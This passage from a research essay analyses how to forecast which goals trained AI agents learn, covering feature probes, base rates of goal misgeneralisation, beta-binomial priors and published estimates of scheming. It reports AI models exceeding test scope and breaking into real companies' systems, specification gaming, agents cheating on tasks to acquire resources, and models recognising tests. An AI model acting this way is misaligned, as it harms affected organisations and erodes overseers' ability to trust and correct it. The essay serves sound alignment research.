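Critics doubt that this makes large models easy to understand. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word piece fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, says it is reasonable to expect that at least some of the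 work will carry over to companies' unpublished designs, but notes that outsiders can't check.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. A single neuron can have one clear function even when a decision depends on thousands of them, so the recent results make a list of candidate features more credible but don't explain how an agent combines those features. Description-length probing can proceed before the dispute is settled, because a probe reads a whole layer and works whether a feature occupies one neuron or many. The dispute matters more for the first step of the procedure, because if neurons can serve as the candidate features, investigators could list them without training a second network.

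Some evidence suggests that such a list would help. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that further training reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in trained models. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained probe is therefore probably better for a feature that the investigator can already label.

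### Ways the forecast can fail

The list of features may be incomplete. If the robot's network recognises cold bays by the compressor's hum and the investigator has measured only signs and distances, the forecast will favour the wrong goal, however precise the measurements are. Using neurons or autoencoders to search for features reduces this risk, but some weight should stay on goals that depend on features nobody has found.

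The agent may also acquire its decisive feature during the new training. The maze agents started with random parameters, so there was little to probe beforehand. Even a pretrained network can change a lot. Yang and Park found that networks with poor representations fitted the new task by reshaping them, and that the networks which generalised well changed least. Lovering and colleagues point out, however, that training may never use a harder feature if an easy one is already enough for a perfect score. An investigator can allow for both possibilities by repeating the measurements at several points in training, and should trust the original forecast less if extractability has changed.

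A probe can also find information the agent doesn't use, as in the puzzle about BERT. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa, most of them pretrained on different amounts of text. The models could represent both grammatical and superficial features after relatively little pretraining, but they began to prefer the grammatical ones only after more than a billion words, and the preference varied considerably between pairs of features. A successful probe therefore shows only that a goal based on the feature is possible. Comparing the feature's extractability with that of its rivals gives a better forecast of whether the agent will use it. After training, the investigator can check the forecast by removing the feature from the agent's activations and seeing whether its choices change.

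Finally, most of these measurements require access to the network's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders for their strongest models. Liu and colleagues tested a substitute that needs only text. They ran a separate, general-purpose text model on responses that supported or opposed each value. This predicted the effects of training substantially better than descriptions of the values did, but significantly worse than the network's activations did. An outsider could also measure a similar open model, but Yang and Park found that two models can have the same pretraining error and still extend the same rule very differently.

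## How often documented agents learned the intended goal

An investigator who can't look inside a network can check which goals similar agents learned. If 17 of the last 20 robots from the same training process learned to take boxes to the cold bay, the next one probably will too. The share of a class of agents that learned a particular goal is a *base rate*. To calculate one, the investigator has to define the class, count every agent in it, and have a rule to decide which goal each agent learned.

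Every agent belongs to many classes. The warehouse robot, for example, belongs to the class of agents trained in simulation and to the class of agents with two possible goals that always coincided in training. The share of agents that learned the intended goal may differ greatly between these classes, and philosophers call the choice between them the *reference class problem*. A class is most useful if its members share the conditions that experiments have shown to matter, such as the share of training situations that distinguish the goals and the reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy.

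The rule for classifying agents has to cover those with no clear goal. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues kept separate counts for agents that died or got stuck and for agents that missed the coin but ran to the end of the level. If 60 of 100 agents pursue the intended goal, 20 pursue a proxy and 20 show no preference, leaving the last 20 out of the total raises the intended goal's rate from 60% to 75%.

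The rate also depends on what the developers wanted. Suppose an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then prefers a yellow gem to a red line. It has the wrong goal only if its developers wanted lines rather than yellow things. Langosco and colleagues qualify their own result in this way. The experimenters had no practical use for the line, so the "intended goal" in such an experiment is partly a label they choose.

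### Why collections of examples give no rate

Shah and colleagues gathered examples of goal misgeneralisation from several kinds of system. In one that Thorstad retells, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept chopping as fast as it could in new environments and deforested them. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues published a list of examples of *specification gaming*, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in its reward function, without doing what its developers wanted. Thorstad retells one of these too, in which a system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of part of the red brick, so it learned to turn the brick instead of stacking it.

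One well-documented case is enough to prove that training can go wrong in a particular way. But a list of cases has no denominator, because few people write up an agent that learned what they wanted. Suppose laboratories train 1,000 agents and 20 of them learn a proxy goal. If researchers report half of the 20 failures and 1% of the 980 successes, a reader will find about ten of each and might conclude that training fails half the time. The true rate is 2%. In general,

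reported odds = true odds × (share of failures reported / share of successes reported).

Nobody knows the last factor for either collection, so an investigator can't work backwards from the length of the list.

The two collections are also relevant to different questions. The Lego system did what its reward function rewarded, so its case is evidence of how often reward functions have flaws and belongs in the estimate of fit. It doesn't show which of two equally rewarded goals an agent tends to learn.

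Many of the misgeneralisation cases come from environments that somebody built to be ambiguous. In the original version of the maze game, the cheese appears at a random place. Langosco and colleagues moved it to the upper right corner in every training maze, which created the proxy "go to the corner" and removed the mazes that would have trained it away. This was a sensible way to find out whether goal misgeneralisation could happen at all. It can't show how often an ordinary training environment contains such a good proxy. The overall rate is a product:

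P(agent learns a proxy) = P(a good proxy exists) × P(agent learns it, given that it exists).

If one environment in ten had a good proxy and agents learned it 80% of the time, agents would learn a proxy 8% of the time overall. The experiments estimate only how often agents learn a good proxy when one exists. Langosco and colleagues expect good proxies to be common in real tasks, because complex environments tend to contain many proxies, but they did not survey any real tasks.

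### Counts from controlled experiments

A few studies do have denominators, though they don't all count agents.

| Study | Training condition | Test | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Yellow line, textured maze | Red line or yellow gem | 100 agents | Most strongly preferred the gem |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | The same agents | Green line or yellow gem | 100 agents | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
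| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Yellow line, black maze | Red line or green line | 100 agents | Roughly even split, many with no strong preference |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | White line, black maze | Yellow line or white gem | 512 agents | One capable agent strongly preferred the gem |
| Langosco and colleagues | Yellow line, textured maze | Red line or yellow gem | 102 choices | 89% for the gem |
| Langosco and colleagues | Coin always at the end | Coin in a random place | Test levels | Agents generally ran past the coin |
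| Langosco and colleagues | Coin moved in 2% of levels | Coin in a random place | Test levels | Agents reached the coin far more often |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | 1% of levels distinguishing | Distinguishing levels | Average score over several agents | Ordinary training failed in two worlds out of three |
| Brown and Young | One or two goal objects in turn | 276 pairs of objects | 298 agents | A score for every object, with no single goal per agent |

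If the developers intended the agents to seek lines, the share that clearly learned something else ranges from most of them to one in 512. All of these agents were trained in one small maze with one algorithm. The first two rows describe the same 100 agents, and changing only the colour of the test line changed how many of them seemed to want lines. A prior weight taken from any single row would therefore depend on the colours and backgrounds used in that experiment.

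The average scores in the minimax regret study can't be turned into a base rate, because an average doesn't show how many agents learned each goal.

Pooling the rows into one sample would also give more weight to experiments that trained more agents. Suppose 90 of 100 agents learn a proxy in one experiment and 2 of 20 do in another. The pooled rate is 92 out of 120, or 77%, only because the first team trained more agents. As evidence about a new training process, these results are closer to two observations than to 120, and they mainly show that the rate could be almost anything.

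The random seed can also affect what a language model learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite work by Sellam and colleagues, who retrained the same language model with different seeds and found that some of the resulting models were visible outliers on a measure of gender bias.

### From a count to a prior weight

When the class does match the new agent, the arithmetic is simple. Let q be the unknown share of agents from this process that learn the proxy goal. If every value of q between 0 and 1 starts out equally probable, and k of n agents learned the proxy, the probability that the next one will is

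(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is a *beta-binomial* calculation. The beta distribution describes what the investigator believes about q, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible count. With 3 proxy learners in 20 agents, the answer is 4/22, or about 18%. The rate q has a 95% probability of lying between about 5% and 36%.

The uniform starting point is another case of equal weights, so its effect should be checked. Jeffreys proposed an alternative that adds 0.5 to each count instead of 1. This lowers the 18% only slightly, to 17%. The choice matters much more when no failures have occurred. If none of ten agents learned a proxy, the uniform version gives 8% and Jeffreys' gives 4.5%.

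The new agent usually differs from the old ones. The investigator can allow for this by multiplying both counts by a discount d between 0 and 1, so that each old agent counts as a fraction of a relevant one. If the next warehouse robot has a different camera and the investigator sets d at 1/4, the 20 agents count as five. The proxy's weight becomes (0.75 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 25%, and the standard deviation of q roughly doubles, from 8 percentage points to 15.

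That discount pulls the weight towards one half, which is merely where the uniform distribution started. It is better to discount towards an estimate from the other sources. Suppose fit and extractability together suggest 10% for the proxy, and the investigator trusts this as much as a count of ten agents. The formula becomes

(1 + 3d) / (10 + 20d).

With d = 1 the weight is 13%, with d = 1/4 it is about 12%, and with d = 0 it goes back to 10%.

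No formula gives d. The colour mazes suggest a low value whenever an agent's input has changed, since a new background alone changed the result there. Agents that share a pretrained network should also count for less when the new agent starts from a different one. A discount is the wrong adjustment when the investigator knows which way a difference should move a goal's weight. For example, if the nearest bay is warm in 5% of the next robot's training deliveries, "the nearest bay" should lose weight, but discounting the old count might raise it.

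### What the frontier figures count

For the most capable models, companies and outside evaluators publish rates of bad behaviour, which are easy to mistake for rates of unintended goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

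All 43 runs used the same trained model, so they provide a sample of only one for estimating how often models like this have unintended goals. The 21% rate (nine in 43) therefore can't serve as that probability. The model may have had a single unintended goal in every run and found an opportunity to act on it in nine, or it may have had the goal its developers intended and misjudged what the exercise allowed. To choose between these explanations, an investigator has to know what the model did at each opportunity and what it believed at the time.

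A second set of incidents shows how much a rate of behaviour depends on its denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought a model might have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It then found the fourth in transcripts the first scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found no other case as severe, so the rate fell to one in 120 million.

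The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, although the models behaved no better. Most of the added transcripts probably gave a model no chance to break into anything. The useful denominator for a forecast is the number of runs in which the model had that chance.

Those four incidents are also weak evidence about goals. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that wanted only to complete the exercise would attack whatever it believed was the target, and so would a model that didn't care about harming real companies. A model's behavior when it had good evidence that the systems were real would distinguish these two possibilities much better.

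Evaluators can also miss bad behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It also worried that the model may have recognised some tests as tests. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A low measured rate of bad behaviour may therefore be partly due to how it was measured.

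METR (2026) also collects incidents from several companies and, in a June 2026 progress report, plots them by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user wanted. The collection is better organised than the older lists and helps an investigator decide which goal hypotheses to include. Like those lists, it has no count of the agents that did nothing wrong.

Anthropic uses earlier models as a prior. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Experience with prior models" under the heading "Prior expectations". The August *Risk Report* argues that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. This reasoning has some merit because the models share a developer and much of their training.

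But the class is small. If a developer had trained ten earlier models and all ten were free of such misalignment, the uniform calculation would still give the next one a probability of 8%. Bringing this below 1% would take 99 models without such misalignment. A lower figure has to come mostly from other evidence, such as the training incentives and the alignment tests that Anthropic's reports also discuss. The models' similar training makes them a more relevant class, but a flaw in the shared process could affect them all. The calculation also assumes that the ten models were correctly judged to be free of misalignment.

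### Models with planted goals

Researchers sometimes train a model to have a hidden goal so that they can study it or test whether auditors can find it. These models don't belong in the count, because the researchers decide how many to make. If a team plants a goal in 10 of 20 models, the team chose that 50% rate. In one sense these models are successes, since each learned the goal its trainers intended.

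Deliberately misaligned research models can still inform a prior in two ways. One is through how hard they are to produce. Anthropic's February report lists the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models among its prior expectations. If researchers struggle to produce such a model on purpose, ordinary training is somewhat less likely to produce one by accident. The inference is modest, because ordinary training of a large model is far longer and more varied than most research experiments. The August report concludes only that severe misalignment of this kind is "somewhat unlikely".

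Planted goals also help estimate how often a test catches a bad goal. Suppose auditors find 8 of 10 planted goals. Adding one to both the number found and the number missed gives an estimated 9/12, or 75%, chance of catching the next. A goal that arose naturally could be harder to find, particularly in a model that is better at hiding it, so 75% is probably too high for the cases that matter most.

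### What past agents could have revealed

Thorstad argues that the documented cases give little reason to fear catastrophe. An agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To seek permanent control over humanity, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else enough to outweigh that harm. Thorstad says that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to this, and that many examples depend on very simple systems. Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. A small maze agent may hoard keys, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. GPT-4o called the strategy inefficient when Thorstad asked about it.

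The argument's distinction between unintended and dangerous goals is sound, because even an accurate base rate for unintended goals would greatly overstate the rate of dangerous ones. The exchange about keys is less persuasive, because it shows only what the model knows. A reward-seeker or a schemer would give the same answer, so the answer hardly changes the odds of either relative to an agent with the intended goal.

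The main reply is that earlier agents lacked the abilities that would have made a dangerous goal visible. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let v be the probability that an agent with a dangerous goal would have revealed it by now. Compare the hypothesis that 10% of agents in some class have such a goal with the hypothesis that none do. If 20 agents have revealed nothing, the probability of that record under the first hypothesis is

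(1 − 0.1v)^20.

With v = 0.9, this is about 0.15, so the clean record favours the second hypothesis by more than 6 to 1. With v = 0.05, it is about 0.90, so the record provides almost no evidence. An agent in a grid world has a v near zero, because it can't do anything dangerous whatever it wants. Thousands of harmless maze agents are therefore very weak evidence about whether a capable agent would seek power.

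For current models, the value of v is in dispute. Anthropic claims in its August report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would make v high, but it lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. METR's reviewers, who worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report, agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, the low risk won't carry over to a more capable successor. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains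 very worried about future ones.

The record has also become less reassuring. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet in mid-2026, hacked other companies, and coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Their account is an advocate's, since they have long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. These incidents fall far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, so they don't refute Thorstad's claim about known cases. But they weaken the expectation that more capable systems misbehave in milder ways, because no maze agent could have done anything like this.

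Good behaviour is also more informative when a model is more capable. If a model could break into a company and has many unmonitored chances to do so but never does, its restraint is better evidence about its goals than results from any number of grid-world agents. The investigator should therefore give the older experiments most weight on questions that researchers can study with simple agents, such as how a training mixture affects the choice between two visible features. For dangerous goals, the useful reference class is recent models that had both the ability and the opportunity to act on them, and there are still very few of those.

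## Combining the sources into one prior and testing it

To make a forecast, an investigator needs a single set of weights that add up to 1. The investigator can start from the record of similar agents, then correct for differences in the new agent's training.

### A prior for agents trained on a yellow line

Suppose a team wants agents that seek lines and plans to train them to reach a yellow line in a maze, a task that Langosco and colleagues introduced. The team will give each trained agent two choices, first between a red line and a yellow gem, then between a green line and a yellow gem. Three goal hypotheses each predict a different pair of choices.

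- **Line shape:** the agent seeks lines, so it takes the line in both tests.
- **Yellow colour:** the agent seeks things that are bright in both the red and the green channel, so it takes the gem in both tests.
- **Single channel:** the agent looks for brightness in only one of these channels and prefers a line if it can see both objects. It takes the line in one test and the gem in the other.

The closest evidence comes from 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a yellow line against black backgrounds. They plotted each agent's preferences but did not sort the agents by goal, so the starting shares are a judgement. Single-channel agents and agents using both channels seemed common, while the experimenters singled out as unusual one agent that preferred red and green lines to the gem. Shares of 10% for line shape, 40% for yellow colour and 50% for a single channel are among many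 that fit these observations.

The shares are easiest to adjust as *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of the odds), because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. Relative to yellow colour, line shape starts at ln(0.10/0.40) = −1.39 and single channel at ln(0.50/0.40) = +0.22.

The team's plan differs from the earlier training in three ways, one of which affects fit. In 1% of the training mazes, the team will add a yellow gem that ends the episode without reward. An agent that seeks yellow goes to whichever yellow object is nearer, so it loses the full one-point reward in about half of these mazes, an average loss of 0.005 points across all training mazes. At the selection strength of 200 used earlier, this lowers the log-odds of yellow colour by 200 × 0.005 = 1. Agents with either of the other goals go to the line and lose nothing.

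The team will also use the network design from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, and this may change which features are available. Brown and Young's fitted model gives each feature a strength, which governs how much an agent comes to value that feature when trained on it. The strengths average 6.16 for the four shapes that served as goals and 4.68 for red and blue, leaving out black, which matched the maze walls. If this ratio of 1.32 carries over to lines and to yellow, line shape gains ln 1.32 = 0.28.

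Finally, the agents will start from a network the team has already trained to name objects in photographs. Suppose probes need fewer bits to detect lines than to detect either kind of brightness, and an advantage of this size doubled the odds in the team's earlier runs. Line shape then gains ln 2 = 0.69 for extractability.

| Step | Line shape against yellow | Single channel against yellow | Measured or assumed |
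|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | −1.39 | +0.22 | Assumed, guided by published plots |
| Fit | +1.00 | +1.00 | Share of mazes set by the team; selection strength assumed |
| Availability | +0.28 | 0 | Strengths measured in another maze; use as odds assumed |
| Extractability | +0.69 | 0 | Assumed here; a real team would measure it |
| Total | +0.58 | +1.22 | |

The totals correspond to odds of 1.79 for line shape and 3.39 for a single channel, against 1 for yellow colour. Dividing all three by their sum, 6.18, gives 29% for line shape, 55% for a single channel and 16% for yellow colour.

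### Where the sources overlap

Adding log-odds is correct only if each adjustment brings new information, and the availability adjustment probably doesn't. If the network's design makes shapes easy to pick up, it also affected what the network learned from photographs, so the probes have already measured its influence. The starting rate overlaps with availability too, because the earlier agents' choices already reflect their own network's leaning between shape and colour. The right adjustment would be the difference between the two designs' leanings, which nobody has measured. Without the availability term, the weights become 24%, 17% and 59%.

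An investigator who starts from a base rate should use the other sources only to adjust for differences between the new training and the training behind the base rate. The extra gems and the pretrained network are such differences, so they stay in the sum. If the new training were identical to the old, the base rate would need no adjustment, however strong the arguments about simplicity or availability seemed.

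Counting and simplicity overlap as well. Hubinger's count of bit strings already favours short programs, because more strings contain them, so adding a bonus for simplicity would count the same fact twice. Carlsmith finds a similar overlap between two arguments for scheming, which both rely on the large number of possible goals. One is the simplicity argument, and the other is that gradient descent will find a schemer's goal close to whatever goal the agent already has. He concludes that counting underlies much of the overall case for scheming, and gives the simplicity argument little independent weight.

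A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggested that slow reasoning counts against a motivation only by lowering its reward. If so, the prior needs no separate penalty for slow reasoning.

Suppose counting, simplicity and a base rate each favour one goal over another by 4 to 1, but all three reflect the same fact. The combined odds should still be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Treating the sources as independent would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If the sources overlap only partly, the investigator can add a fraction of the log-odds from each source after the first. That fraction is a judgement unless there are past forecasts to estimate it from.

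### Scoring the prior on new agents

To test a prior, the team writes down its weights, the tests and the rule for classifying agents before it trains anything. It then trains many agents with different random seeds and calculates the *log score*, the average of

−ln(probability given to what the agent did).

Lower scores are better. An outcome with zero probability would make the score infinite, so the team needs some weight for agents that match none of its hypotheses. Several of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, for example, navigated well but preferred neither object, and one trained on a red line competently pursued the blue line when offered a blue and a green one. If the team reserves 10% for such agents, its corrected weights become 21%, 16%, 53% and 10%.

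The table compares this prior with the starting rate, which gets the same 10% reserve, and with equal weights. The results for 100 new agents are invented.

| Choices in the two tests | Agents | Worked prior | Starting rate | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line both times | 18 | 21% | 9% | 25% |
| Gem both times | 22 | 16% | 36% | 25% |
| One of each | 45 | 53% | 45% | 25% |
| No clear pattern | 15 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
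| Log score | | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.39 |

For each agent that took the line both times, the worked prior's penalty is −ln 0.21 = 1.56, while the starting rate's is 2.41. The worked prior has a higher penalty on agents that took the gem both times, but it has the lowest average penalty.

Its lead over the starting rate is small enough to be luck. Even if the shares in the table were correct, the starting rate would score better in nearly one in five batches of 100 agents. With 500 agents per batch, that would happen in only about one in 40. Each agent took 40 minutes of computing in the simplified maze, so 500 would take about two weeks on one processor. The team should also start from several pretrained networks, since agents trained from the same network can test the prior only for that network.

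The team scores each agent's two choices as a pair because separate totals for each test would not show which agents switch between the line and the gem.

A simple base rate is usually harder to beat than equal weights. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the cheese's old location in others. A statistical model using three features of the maze predicted its choice correctly in 82.4% of cases. A coin toss would have been right in 50% of cases and always guessing "cheese" in 71.4%, so about two thirds of the model's improvement over a coin toss required no knowledge of the maze. This experiment predicted one agent's choices in different mazes, whereas testing a prior requires predictions about different agents.

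Brown and Young's work comes closer, because they predicted the choices of agents left out of the fitting. In one test, they fitted their model to agents trained without distractors and predicted the choices of agents trained with them. The model's error was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for equal probabilities. Part of such an advantage comes from predicting how often an agent reaches neither object. When they looked only at choices between the two objects, across all their agents, the model's error was 0.075, compared with 0.142 for equal probabilities. They did not compare the model with the average choices of other agents, which would have been a harder baseline to beat.

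Scoring also measures how much overlap between sources worsens a forecast. If agents learn the favoured goal 80% of the time, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.50, where lower is better, and equal weights score 0.69. The forecast of 98.5%, which counted one fact three times, scores 0.85, so the investigator would have done better to ignore the evidence and use equal weights.

### Published numbers for advanced AI

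Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, where scheming means performing well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later. The estimate assumes that the AI is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its own training. It also assumes that developers trained the AI with ordinary pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long real-world tasks.

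Carlsmith draws on counting, simplicity, speed and the path that training takes. He also considers an argument about fit, in which two equally able people stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the eventual pay to make paperclips. The first will probably stack better, and an agent that cares directly about its task might likewise outperform a schemer. Carlsmith finds this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

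Carlsmith did not use a quantitative model to get from these arguments to the 25%. He says he is "just pulling a number from my gut." His report explains why the probability is neither negligible nor close to 1, but the same reasoning could support 10% or 40%.

The estimate would also be hard to score. Someone would have to decide whether an AI met the conditions and what counts as "in substantial part", and a schemer would try to look like an agent with the intended goal. We would learn little even from a conclusive answer about one AI. Finding that it was not a schemer would favour an estimate of 10% over one of 25% by only 0.90/0.75, or 1.2 to 1. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% or less is further from 25%, so the two would be easier to distinguish. Ten independent AIs known not to be schemers would favour 0.1% over 25% by about 18 to 1.

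Ryan Greenblatt's *How will we update about scheming?* (2025) also gives a figure of about 25%, but for the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete. This only weakly confirms Carlsmith's number, because the two estimates cover different AIs and Carlsmith thanks Greenblatt for several of the points in his report. Greenblatt's post is easier to score because it sets out in numbers how he expects to change his mind, so others can check whether he did so as planned when the evidence came in.

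*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* shows why it helps to write down probabilities in advance. The post observes that early reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 knew a great deal about AI training and could reason at length, yet their written reasoning showed no trace of scheming in ordinary training environments. Its author thinks that in 2022 they might have given such models a non-negligible chance of scheming. This is a reasonable update, but "might have" and "non-negligible" are too vague to score. If the author had written down a probability in 2022, it could have been scored, at least on what would appear in the written reasoning.

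The most detailed set of probabilities is in *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. It concerns Agent-3, an imagined AI that does the work of human research engineers. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, listed as Thomas and Eli, each estimated how likely each type of goal was to "feature prominently" in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| Type of goal | Daniel Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
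|---|---|---|---|
| What the written rules specify | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and generally useful means, such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The supplement uses most of the available sources. It argues for reward on the basis of fit, since an AI that tries to get reward should earn more of it. For proxies, it cites human evolution and the maze agent that headed for the corner. For "something else", it cites the large number of other goals, the characters and tropes in the pretraining text, and the possibility that training settles on whatever goal is simplest. Kokotajlo calls predicting which concepts are easy to learn as goals "more an art than a science".

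The forecasters saw the same arguments, but their estimates for reward differ by a factor of ten. The supplement doesn't report how much each argument affected each person's estimate, so a reader can't tell whether the forecasters disagree about fit, inductive bias or what "prominently" means.

Each column adds up to between 250% and 260% because several goals can feature at once. The percentages are therefore not prior weights over competing hypotheses, and Bayes' rule can't update them as a set. All three forecasters also gave a probability of at least 80% that the AI would pursue different goals in different circumstances. Predicting what such an AI will do requires knowing which circumstances bring out which goal, as with the agent that sometimes went to the cheese.

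Each row could still be scored as a separate yes-or-no question if the forecasters agreed on a test. Kokotajlo describes a possible test for reward, in which developers offer Agent-3 real reinforcement for doing something its written rules plainly forbid. Suppose the forecasters had agreed that reward "features prominently" if Agent-3 accepts in more than half of such trials. If it accepted that often, the penalties would be 0.69 for Kokotajlo, 3.00 for Thomas and 1.61 for Eli. If it didn't, they would be 0.69, 0.05 and 0.22, respectively.

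### What has to carry over from small agents

The method for turning measurements into odds might also apply to frontier models if several conditions hold, but a good score in the maze would not justify giving a frontier model a 53% chance of any particular goal.

The link between a feature's extractability and its use has to hold in larger models. Because of hardware limits, Cruz and colleagues could measure description lengths only in the smallest GPT-2, so they used those figures to predict results for GPT-2 large. The larger model still tended to earn more reward on the test prompts when a task's target feature was easier to extract. But this is limited evidence, because the two models belong to the same family and both are tiny by current standards.

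The features measured beforehand also have to persist through training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the internal features of two Qwen models before and after further training. Training on example answers introduced many features specific to the new model, while reinforcement learning mostly kept the existing features and changed how strongly the model used them. This suggests measuring extractability after training on examples, just before reinforcement learning begins. The finding may not extend to the much longer reinforcement learning that frontier models now receive.

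More training can reverse a preference between features, as in singular learning theory. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) predicts that a network will use the feature with the lowest total number of bits. The total is the bits needed to describe a predictor that uses the feature, plus the bits needed to encode the right answers to all the training examples with that predictor. Suppose a simple feature needs 100 bits for the predictor and an average of 0.3 per example, while a complex one needs 600 and 0.1. The simple feature has the lower total up to 2,500 examples, and the complex one has it after that. A prior tested only on short training runs would favour the wrong feature in a long one, unless it accounted for the length of training.

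Maze experiments can't test the prior weight on reward-seekers or schemers, because their goals have no counterpart in small agents. A frontier model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes the outcome harder to score, and it may reflect on what it should want, which a maze agent can't do.

Developers could check how far a method carries over to larger models by increasing model size in steps. They would estimate the method's adjustments on small models, write down forecasts for the next size up, train several models of that size, and compare the forecasts' log score with that of a simple base rate. If the method scored better by a similar margin at each step, they would have some reason to trust it at the next one. If the margin shrank, they could reduce the adjustments in proportion or go back to the base rate. The method would remain hardest to check on the largest models,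 because a developer may train only one of them and a poor prior can score well on a single outcome.
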